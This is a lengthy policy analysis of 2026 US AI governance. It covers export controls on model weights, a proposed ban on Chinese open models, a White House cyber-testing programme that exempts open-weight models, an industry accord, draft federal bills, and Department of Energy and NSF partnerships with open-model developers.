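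The order's legal basis was new. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Commerce relied partly on its power to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review describes it as unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner prompts its model and gets an answer. The order still took effect at once because a single company, Anthropic, controlled access. Fable became available again on 1 July, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. If the models had been open-weight, anyone with a copy could have kept using it even after Commerce sent Anthropic the same letter.

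In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and of the weights of advanced closed models. It excluded weights that a developer had published, an exclusion that *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, exporting the closed weights to any country required a licence, which Commerce would by default refuse outside a short list of allied countries. The rule also covered closed weights that a foreign company had trained abroad in facilities built around American chips.

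A company could therefore have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one customer in India, but not to post the same file publicly. This distinction seems illogical as a way to keep a dangerous model from China, but it makes more sense as a matter of enforcement. An export licence depends on who will receive the item, and nobody can know who will download a public file. To control open weights, Commerce would have had to restrict publication, which is a much larger step than approving a shipment.

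In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. As of July 2026, however, Commerce had never formally removed it, so a future official could perhaps revive the controls on closed weights without writing a new rule.

For Chinese models the difficulty runs the other way, since the weights are coming into the country. Just Security calls the idea of applying export controls to imports puzzling. Axios reported that an Entity List designation would effectively cut off American access, but ComplexDiscovery explains that it would mainly restrict what people send to the listed company. Other measures would reach further, depending on how an American company uses the model:

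| Measure | A company running its own copy of K3 | A cloud company selling access to K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Little direct effect | Limits on any controlled technology it sends Moonshot |
| Sanctions on Moonshot | Unclear, as the download may be exempt | Could not keep its agreement with Moonshot |
| Commerce's power to block risky foreign technology transactions | Unclear, as there may be no transaction | Commerce could block the agreement |
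| Liability for hosts | Depends on how the order defines hosting | Higher costs, or withdrawal of the model |
| Federal purchasing rules | Matters if it sells to the government | Matters if it sells to the government |

The uncertainty about downloads comes from an analysis by Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, which Interconnected describes. He suggests that a court might treat downloading an open model as an exempt transfer of information, and doubts that courts would let the government prohibit it. Moonshot's licence for K3 weakens this protection because it requires any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model, and the government could prohibit that agreement. GLM-5.2 has an ordinary MIT licence, so an American company can host it without dealing with Z.ai, and the government would have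 a weaker case.

Chips are easier to control than files or contracts, because they are physical objects and few companies make the best ones. After earlier controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips, many rented them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes a rule that Commerce posted on 16 November 2026 to stop this. A seller would need a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if it knew the centre was giving companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 223 of its newer B300s. Sellers would also have to find out who the data centre's customers are.

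The rule is the kind of measure Amodei had asked for, and it would cover arrangements like the one Kratsios alleged in Thailand. It can slow the training of future models but cannot affect K3, which is already public. It does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

### Who would pay for a ban

American start-ups had complained before the large companies did. On 22 July Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies warned that denying them models available abroad would act as a "tax on intelligence", raising their costs while foreign competitors kept full access. They cited a survey in which nearly half the founders used open-weight models in their products. The survey covered founders in the coalition's own network and included models that were not Chinese, so it cannot show how many American companies a ban would affect, though it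 suggests that many start-ups like those surveyed would be affected.

Small companies would suffer more than large ones even if the law treated them alike. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a company would need about 20 H100 chips just to hold them in memory. A large company could buy the chips and run its own copy, which sanctions might not reach. A start-up would normally rent access from a host, which is the business the government could most easily stop. If that happened, the start-up would have to move to a weaker open model or pay a closed developer's prices.

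The Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to one that an American company had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. The question matters to start-ups such as Anysphere, which built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If the ban covered derivatives, Anysphere would lose its own extra training along with Moonshot's weights. Otherwise, companies could avoid the ban by adapting a model slightly and renaming it.

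Officials could discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Ball describing the creation of just enough regulatory risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off". He warned against also frightening the largest cloud companies, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers". Banks and hospitals would probably respond to such pressure first. A small company without a legal department would have to guess what the government wanted and could not challenge an unwritten rule, even though this approach might seem gentler than a ban.

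Closed developers would gain customers from a ban on Chinese open models. American developers of open models, such as Arcee and Reflection, might also gain because they would face fewer free rivals, yet both companies signed the letter. They may have feared that a power to restrict Chinese weights would later be applied to their own. Replit's president said that a ban would "create an awful precedent".

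American companies could also lose access to new Chinese models because of decisions in Beijing. On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on some of the country's AI technology and required companies to register such exports immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposed thresholds include two trillion parameters, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. K3 has 2.8 trillion. The Chinese government said the controls would not cover access through apps and APIs, so a future model of that size might be available to Americans only as a service run by its developer. A company that had chosen Chinese weights to keep its data at home would then have to find another model or send the data to China.

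## The White House testing programme that leaves open models out

In July 2026, some officials were debating whether to ban Chinese models while others were finishing a programme to test the most powerful AI models before release. Dario Amodei wanted such tests to be mandatory and to cover both open and closed models. The White House made them voluntary, and on 4 August it told companies that open-weight models were exempt.

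### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, although his administration had generally resisted new rules on AI. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In May, Trump abandoned a stricter draft that would have given the government 90 days of access to each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

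The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), limits the tests to hacking ability. The programme has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified set of tests, after consulting the White House and NIST.
2. The director of the NSA uses the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
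3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

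A developer that takes part gives up time and gives the government some say over who uses the model first. In return, the agencies promise to protect its trade secrets and may tell it what they learn about the model. Taking part also avoids the suspicion that refusing might bring. The order rules out using the programme to create a compulsory licence, but according to Mondaq, taking part might be close to mandatory in practice.

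Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House also asked OpenAI that month to limit its next model to government-approved users, Semafor reported. Seeing this happen to their rivals gave other companies a strong reason to volunteer for testing.

Officials introduced the distinction between open and closed models two months after the order, in the framework they wrote to carry it out. The order itself makes no such distinction.

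### What companies learned on 4 August

White House officials went through the finished framework with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. They did not publish it, so public accounts rely on unnamed people who knew its contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a model qualifies only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a risk to national security. The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

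During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean that the developer's own staff would lose some access, which would hinder a laboratory that uses its unreleased models for its own work. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release and divided the review among several parts of the administration.

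Nvidia, which publishes open models, had staff at the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. The timing does not prove that he influenced the exemption, but companies that were not at the meetings had no comparable chance to comment and could not read the rules afterwards.

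### American models or Chinese ones

The first reports seemed to disagree about whose models were exempt. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*) stressed American models such as Nvidia's. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg article in the Straits Times, led with Chinese ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, Politico) said the exemption applied to open models generally.

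All three accounts fit the definition that Axios reported, because if only closed models qualify, an open model is exempt wherever it comes from. The accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The exemption for Chinese models was striking news because Kimi K3 had just alarmed investors, but it changed very little in practice, since Moonshot was never likely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. The exemption did change the position of American companies such as Nvidia and Meta, which might otherwise have felt the same pressure to volunteer as OpenAI.

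The exemption may not be permanent. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, drawing on American reports, said that open-weight models might have to go through review later if their abilities advanced sharply. Under the definition Axios described, officials would have to rewrite the framework before they could require this. If a developer offers a model through its own service for three months and then publishes the weights, the model is closed when it first reaches the public, and nobody outside the programme can tell whether the exemption applies.

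The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*) wrote then that it was unclear which models the framework covered and who could see it. In June, the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*). CAISI nevertheless published results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in September. The public therefore knows a fair amount about how the government rates Chinese open models, but almost nothing about the government's reviews of American closed models.

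### The case for the exemption

The White House has not explained its decision. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that week that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and, in another interview, that the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source". Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* identifies this interest as the most likely motive, because American companies may publish more models and compete better with China if they can publish without a government review.

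A month's delay would seriously hurt a developer in this market. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after it released GLM-5.2, so an American rival that waited 30 days would lose about half that time. The secure storage and access records would also cost money. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues more generally that safety rules based on closed models put open developers at a disadvantage, because a developer that keeps custody of its model can comply much more easily.

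Including open models would also have slowed American developers but not Chinese ones, a difficulty that Amodei's mandatory tests would share.

Tech Brew suggests another reason for leaving open models out, which is that a review would be fairly ineffective because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. This would be a good objection to a programme that checked how often models refuse, but the agencies' task under the order is to measure what a model can do. Testers can remove the refusals before they start, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and the result would still hold after the model is published.

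The best practical defence of the exemption is that it probably made no difference in August. American open models were well behind the leading closed ones, so they were unlikely to have state-of-the-art hacking abilities.

### The case against it

The programme covers a model only if it is state of the art, poses a risk to national security and is closed. The first two conditions already exclude every weak model, open or closed, so the third matters only for open models that are both state of the art and a risk to national security. The main problem with the exemption is therefore that it excuses only the open models the government would otherwise most want to examine, and makes no difference to the ordinary ones that people usually defend.

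Testing before release matters most for open models, because officials can force a closed model offline, as they did in June, but cannot recall published weights.

CAISI tests open models once they are available, though it tested Kimi K3 a few days before its release. These tests help defenders decide what to repair first and give officials a baseline for judging the next release, but they come too late to affect the release of the model being tested.

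Even if the White House dropped the exemption, the wording "state-of-the-art" could still exclude some capable open models. The order was a response to models like Mythos Preview. By August, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at attacking browsers, but the best closed models had become more capable. An American open model that reached the same level in the autumn could have the abilities that prompted the order without being state of the art. A fixed capability threshold would work better.

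Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the exemption for open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The effect seems likely to be small, because Chinese developers would not have joined the programme anyway. Their main benefit is that American competitors with closed models may face a month's delay.

The case for exempting weaker models is strong, but it does not extend to an American open model that could attack software as well as Mythos Preview. The White House could have included such models and exempted the rest without burdening most open developers. It would still have had no authority over Chinese developers, but a month for trusted partners to repair their systems would be worth having whenever a developer was willing to wait.

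### Who signed the September accord

On 29 September, eight weeks after the meeting, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that nearly two dozen technology executives attended the lunch where the accord was agreed.

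Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists four layers of protection in the one-page accord: internal controls on models, a team inside the company to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from both. The controls cover biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, so the accord is broader than the June order in this respect.

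The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. In the same article, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

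On 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They must have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee review their compliance by the same day. Outsiders will at least be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor on time, but the auditor's findings may not become public.

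Four of the six signatories to the accord publish model weights, so doing so did not keep a company out. But no smaller developer signed, and neither Arcee nor Ai2 has a formal role in the work that follows. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring points out that they claim in the accord to speak for everyone "training and deploying frontier models." Customers or legislators may later expect smaller developers to meet standards written by their largest competitors.

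The accord also fits open models poorly. It asks companies to monitor their models in deployment, which Nvidia can do for copies it hosts but not for copies that other people have downloaded. An auditor could instead examine how Nvidia decided to publish a model and whether it tested the model after hostile fine-tuning, which would probably be more useful than reviewing monitoring that covers only some users.

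### Drawing the line by revenue or computing power

In June two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Its main safety duties would apply to developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these companies would have to publish a safety plan, hire a licensed auditor every six months, and disclose before each release which risks they had assessed. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

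The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. By mid-September none of these had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The FRONTIER Act has several tiers, and Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* reports that only "very large" developers would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation. These are companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

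A revenue threshold is easy to apply and roughly indicates which developers can afford an auditor. It would almost certainly exempt Arcee. But it is a poor measure of danger. Reflection AI, for example, probably has enough funding to train a very powerful model long before it earns $500 million in a year. A threshold based on computing power would be more likely to cover such a company. De Mooy warns, though, that developers can structure training to stay under a limit, and that later fine-tuning can make a model more capable without crossing it.

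Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and information about its design and use, does not have to prepare some of the technical documents required of closed developers. It must still respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. The Act therefore reduces paperwork for weaker open models but keeps the safety duties for the strongest, which is almost the reverse of the White House framework.

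| Scheme | What brings a model or company in | Powerful open model from Meta | Equally powerful open model from a smaller developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House testing | Closed, state of the art and a security risk | Out | Out |
| September accord | The company signed | In, though Meta cannot monitor downloaded copies | Out |
| Draft Great American AI Act | A very powerful model and revenue above $500 million | In | Out of the main duties |
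| EU AI Act | Duties for all general-purpose models, with more above 10^25 operations | In | In |

All three American schemes leave out a smaller developer like Arcee, but for different reasons. Even if the White House ended the exemption for open models, Arcee would probably stay outside the testing programme because its models are not advanced enough.

### Whether smaller developers are better off outside

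Smaller developers disagree about being left out of the programme. Nolan reports that some people see an advantage for companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer regulatory obstacles. Avoiding a review could save these companies a lot of time and work. Arcee trained its largest model in 33 days, so a 30-day review would take almost as long. A company of about 30 people would also have to store the model securely and answer questions from several agencies while still paying its staff. OpenAI can sell its existing models while it waits, but a start-up may have promised its investors or first big customer a release by a certain date.

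Joining the programme would also bring political risks. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could lead to "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration." Anthropic has had the money and lawyers to fight the Pentagon in court, but a small company in the same position might do as officials asked.

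However, the large companies may learn things from the tests that smaller ones cannot easily find out for themselves. Few small developers could match OpenAI's effort to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, and none can run classified government tests. The order allows the agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", so officials could help a company like Arcee without changing the order. That help would be limited because the tests cover hacking but not biology, and a small company may not have anyone with the security clearance to see detailed results.

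Information about threats may be more valuable to an open developer than to a closed one, because an open developer depends on investigators and governments to tell it how people misuse downloaded copies. The order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software flaws and repair them. The order does not limit the clearinghouse to developers of covered models, so officials could include smaller developers in it while leaving them out of the 30-day review. However, the clearinghouse deals with software flaws and not directly with how criminals use AI.

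The exemption's effect on the reputation of open models is harder to judge. According to Nolan, some people in the industry fear that it will push customers towards "government-approved" closed models, and companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. A hospital choosing between a model the NSA has reviewed and one it has not may well pick the first, particularly if its insurer asks about the review. But there is no public evidence yet that customers have switched for this reason. Customers can also learn little from the review, because its standards are secret and it covers a model's hacking ability, not its accuracy or how well it protects patients' records.

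For now the savings look more certain than the losses, but mainly because smaller developers' models are still weak. As those models improve, it makes less sense to publish them when nobody has run the tests their developers cannot afford. *Response to WH Executive Order*, from the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade group, asked for a framework that would "work for companies of all sizes." Bringing smaller developers into the existing programme would not achieve this, because the programme suits companies that can pause a launch for a month and negotiate with the NSA.

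### A testing service on a smaller scale

The government could instead offer a voluntary service designed for smaller developers. CAISI would be better suited to run it than the NSA, since it already tests open models and can publish its findings. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes two parts of the June draft that would help. One would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. The other would have the Energy Department, NIST and the NSF set up testbeds where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together.

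Most models would need very little testing. A developer could submit a copy shortly before release, and CAISI could run a short set of private tests and compare the scores with those of the strongest models people can already download. A small research model like Ai2's would need no further testing. If a model's scores came close to or exceeded those of existing models, testers would fine-tune it for misuse, as a serious attacker might, and test it again. The computing for each round of fine-tuning and retesting might cost $1 million or more, so a tenth of CAISI's proposed budget would cover ten rounds a year at most. That is probably enough, because few smaller developers produce models near the frontier.

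De Mooy's proposals for the main programme would be even more useful here. She wants the government to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, limit how long a review can last, give written reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. If the time ran out, the developer could release its model. That rule matters a great deal to a company short of cash, because a missed deadline could otherwise do as much damage as a ban.

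A voluntary service would tend to attract careful developers rather than careless ones. Those developers would still learn something they did not know, and the results would help officials judge whether they needed stronger rules. The service could also stop being voluntary, as the June programme arguably did within weeks. If federal agencies or insurers began to insist on a CAISI test, a developer that could not get an appointment would lose business. CAISI could reduce this risk by describing what it tested without declaring any model approved.

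Deciding what should happen when the tests find a dangerous ability would be harder. CAISI could not order a developer to keep its weights private, and a company that published after an official warning might face lawsuits if someone used the model to cause harm. Some developers might therefore prefer not to request testing. Keeping the results confidential until release would make the service more attractive to them and give them time to remove the ability or look for a partner to host the model. But CAISI would then have to decide whether to warn others if a developer still planned to publish. The published rules of any such service should settle this before the first developer submits a model.

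## How federal science programmes came to include open-model developers

On 4 August 2026 White House officials told companies that open-weight models would be exempt from security testing. Three days later the Department of Energy invited developers to supply open-weight models for scientific research. The department was already working on such a model with Arcee, which has no formal part in the testing programme or the September accord.

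The invitation to open-model developers came through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission through its 17 national laboratories and is connecting their supercomputers, data and instruments to a shared AI platform. The mission's first partners were mostly large companies. Open-model specialists joined later, and neither they nor the department has announced any federal payment.

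### The first 24 partners

On 18 December 2025, the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), each had either expressed interest after a public request for information or already had a project with the department or its laboratories. A small company could qualify by answering the request. The list included a few young firms, such as Radical AI, which uses AI to discover new materials, but did not include Arcee, Reflection or Ai2.

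All 24 signed memoranda of understanding, which record what two sides hope to do together and usually commit neither to spend money. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a framework for sharing information and a path to later agreements on specific projects. Anthropic made a more definite offer to supply Claude and a team of engineers to build AI agents and other tools for the laboratories, according to EnergyNow (2025). The start-ups Cerebras and Groq would supply chips suited to scientific work.

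OpenAI had already installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories had also tried advanced models on problems from their own fields and told the developers how the models performed. A newcomer without this feedback would have to find out what scientists need in some other way.

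If a developer publishes its model's weights, however, laboratory scientists can download and use the model without an agreement. Meta was not among the 24, but in July 2026 it announced that its models were being used in some of the first Genesis projects, including work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A developer gains users this way, but no income or access to the laboratories' data.

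### Reflection AI's memorandum

Reflection announced on 22 May 2026 that it had signed a memorandum with the department. It would provide the "foundational" layer of AI for all 17 laboratories, according to Hansen at the government-technology site MeriTalk. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* adds that Reflection would supply models that the department could adapt to its own data, and would use the department's computers as the models went into Genesis projects. Reflection would probably run models on those computers rather than train new ones. It has separate billion-dollar computing deals with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026).

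At the time, Reflection had not published an advanced model, so outside scientists could not judge what the laboratories would get. It did not announce any payment, and neither side answered Hansen's questions. A Department of Energy list of more than 60 partners, online in about June, included Hugging Face but not Reflection. The list may just have been incomplete, since Anthropic was missing too.

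Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, told Axios that scientists can't make discoveries with a closed model, which he compared to doing rocket science while only being allowed to look at the rocket. This overstates the case. A physicist who asks a model to repair a simulation program mainly needs the repair to work, and Los Alamos was already using OpenAI's models for research. Laskin is more convincing when he says that scientists need to customise a model, because some laboratories have kinds of data that no commercial developer has trained on.

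Reflection published the weights of its first model, Beam, on 16 October. Beam has about 500 billion parameters, and the company says it reasons about as well as GLM-5.2. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the release includes code for fine-tuning and tools that measure how fine-tuning changes the model's abilities and safeguards. Compressed versions are also available for people with less hardware. Anyone, including the laboratories, can therefore download Beam, but by early December neither Reflection nor the laboratories had announced that the laboratories were using it.

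Reflection is also a poor example of a smaller developer gaining entry to these programmes, because it has held talks to raise $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion.

### Genesis-Science-1

Arcee and the department announced Genesis-Science-1, or GS1, on 22 July. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a language model with roughly a trillion parameters, about two and a half times as many as Arcee's Trinity Large. A separate control system will run the model's tools and record its work.

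GS1 is for messy scientific computing work. A researcher may inherit an old Fortran program, a simulation that stopped halfway and logs that contradict one another, and have to decide which results to trust and what to run next. Arcee will build practice environments, which it calls workbenches, to teach GS1 this kind of work. Each contains the code, data, tools, logs and failures from a piece of research. The model has to plan the work, run programs, recover when a tool fails, change its approach if the evidence changes, and write a report. Contributors can supply tests and scoring guides for judging its attempts. The first workbenches will cover areas such as updating supercomputer code, analysing experiments, materials science and energy systems.

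Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) divides the work as follows:

| Part of the project | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Computing | Arcee, which has also invited offers of extra capacity |
| Data | The laboratories and outside contributors, with Arcee preparing it for training |
| Research problems | Scientists and engineers at the laboratories |
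| Training and the control system | Arcee |
| Evaluation | Laboratory scientists design the tests and judge the results, and Arcee helps to run them |
| Release | Arcee |

Arcee plans to publish the weights, a technical report, and some workbenches and demonstrations. Neither partner has promised to publish the training data or the training code, so GS1 will be open-weight but not necessarily fully open.

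The partners have not mentioned any federal payment to Arcee. Garfinkle (2026), in *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million*, reports that part of Arcee's private funding round in September will go towards expanding the partnership. Based on the public record, the start-up and its investors are paying to train a model that carries the name of a government programme, while the government contributes data and its scientists' time.

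The computing alone could be a heavy burden. Mint reports that Arcee trained Trinity Large on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. The 33-day run used about 1.6 million chip-hours. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses at a time multiplied by the amount of training text. Arcee has not given either figure for GS1. If both grew in proportion to the size of the model, GS1 would need about six times as much computing as Trinity Large, or about 10 million chip-hours. A more efficient design or less text would reduce this.

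Arcee said in July that it would release GS1 later in the year. In August FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* described the model as under development, and as of 5 December neither partner had announced its release.

### Why a laboratory might want the weights

The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* states that a laboratory may need to run a model on its own systems, keep the same version for years, adapt it to a specialised field, and avoid depending permanently on another organisation's API. Arcee's announcement contains the same passage almost word for word. The passage is therefore better read as the two partners' shared argument than as an independent finding by the department.

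The first need is real, but closed models can also meet it. OpenAI, for example, put closed models on a government supercomputer at Los Alamos. However, a laboratory needs the developer's agreement to host a closed model, and it may not be free to alter the model or move it to another machine. If the weights are published, the laboratory can do both within the terms of the licence.

Adaptation is probably the strongest of the four reasons. A laboratory may use simulation software that few outsiders have seen, and even a highly capable general model will make mistakes with it. If the laboratory has the model's weights, it can correct these mistakes by fine-tuning the model on its own computers, without sending its examples to the developer.

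To repeat a result, a second team needs the same model version and the instructions, settings and tools that the first team used. Even then, the model may give a different answer because it chooses its words partly at random. GS1's control system is supposed to record each instruction, tool request, code change and dataset so that another researcher can follow the work.

If GS1 correctly predicts the strength of a new alloy, the second team may not be able to check whether the model worked out the answer or was trained on the measurement. Someone with a fully open model can search its training data to find out, but only the people who have GS1's training data can do the same for GS1.

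The department acknowledges that open weights do not make a model safe to use. A laboratory still needs permissions, evaluations, audit logs and sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running programs. People will have to approve decisions that involve safety, security, publication or the use of resources, and GS1 will not have unrestricted access to the department's systems.

These controls apply only to the laboratories' own use of the model. Arcee does not list the control system among the things it plans to publish, so even a careful university department might have to build its own.

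### The open call

The August initiative invites other organisations to do some of what Arcee is doing. The Department of Energy (2026) asked for finished open-weight models, scientific training data, and teams to fine-tune GS1 and its successors for particular fields.

The department wants the models to have "transparent provenance", so a developer would have to show where its model came from. Ai2 could do this easily because it publishes its training data. A company that built its model on Kimi or Qwen would presumably find it much harder, since it could not fully account for what the original developer did. The department has not explained how strictly it will apply this condition.

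Data contributors face more formal checks. According to the initiative's website, run by Argonne National Laboratory for the Department of Energy (2026), before a final selection reviewers consider an application's scientific fit, the rights to the material, whether experts and tests are ready, and whether the material will work technically. Successful applicants can try GS1 early and will receive credit in the technical report. The department does not mention paying them.

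The first deadlines were very short. Arcee's announcement had set 6 August, the day before the department's press release, as the last day to apply with data for the early stages of training. The department moved the deadline to 14 August and wanted the data by 28 August. Only an organisation with a clean dataset that it already had permission to share could easily meet these dates. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and director of the Genesis Mission, said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the laboratories themselves have a lot of work to do on their data.

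The department expects to set new deadlines every three months. If Arcee keeps to its schedule, data from the later rounds will arrive too late for most of GS1's training, so it will be more useful for the models that follow.

The department asks only that developers offering a finished model send an email. It has not said how it will choose among the offers or what a successful developer will receive. In September its website still listed Arcee as the only partner.

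### The grant to Ai2

In August 2025, a year before the open call, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for scientific research. The NSF would contribute $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, including its own computing systems and software. Noah Smith of Ai2 and the University of Washington leads the project, called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science. Researchers at universities in Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico also take part.

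The grant comes to about $30 million a year over the planned five years, 50% more than Arcee spent on all of its 2025 models. That is large for academic computer science but small compared with the budgets of the leading laboratories. Ai2 could use it to pay for many research models and perhaps some fairly large ones, but not to keep pace with OpenAI.

The NSF treated the models as research infrastructure, like a telescope that many scientists share. Ai2 therefore has to publish the training data and checkpoints as well as the weights, because a university cannot afford to produce them itself. The grant does not depend on Ai2 finding customers, whereas Arcee eventually has to earn back its investors' money.

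In December 2026, the award had more than three years left and Ai2 was still publishing fully open models, including the Olmicro family. Scientists can study the Olmicro checkpoints, but few companies would pay for them.

### Shared computing

The National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, gives researchers computing time instead of money. The NSF started it as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and a group of companies. Nvidia offered about $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. Researchers apply with a description of their project.

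The pilot was meant mainly for universities and non-profits. A start-up or small business could apply only if it already held a federal grant, which would exclude many companies that train open models commercially. Ai2 could apply as a non-profit, but Arcee would first have needed a federal grant.

Even an eligible developer would find NAIRR more useful for experiments than for training a large model. The filtering run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2,900 chip-hours, which a shared programme could reasonably provide. Training Trinity Large took more than 500 times as much. If officials gave one company that much time, they would have to turn away hundreds of smaller projects.

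The programme is becoming more permanent, as the AI Action Plan recommended. In September 2026 the NSF announced that it was setting up an operations centre for NAIRR, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence*. The centre should make the programme easier to run, but how much computing researchers get will still depend on what Congress and the companies provide.

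### Which route suits a smaller developer

The four arrangements ask very different things of a developer:

| Route | What the developer receives | What it provides | Federal money for the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum, as with Reflection | A role in the laboratories and use of their computers | Models the laboratories can adapt | None announced | Beam is public, but no announced use in the laboratories |
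| Joint development, as with Arcee | Scientific data, problems and expert evaluation | Computing, training and release | None announced | GS1 not yet released |
| Grant, as with Ai2 | Money, equipment and software | Fully open models | $75 million | In progress |
| Shared computing through NAIRR | Computing time | A research proposal | None, but the computing is free | Operations centre being set up |

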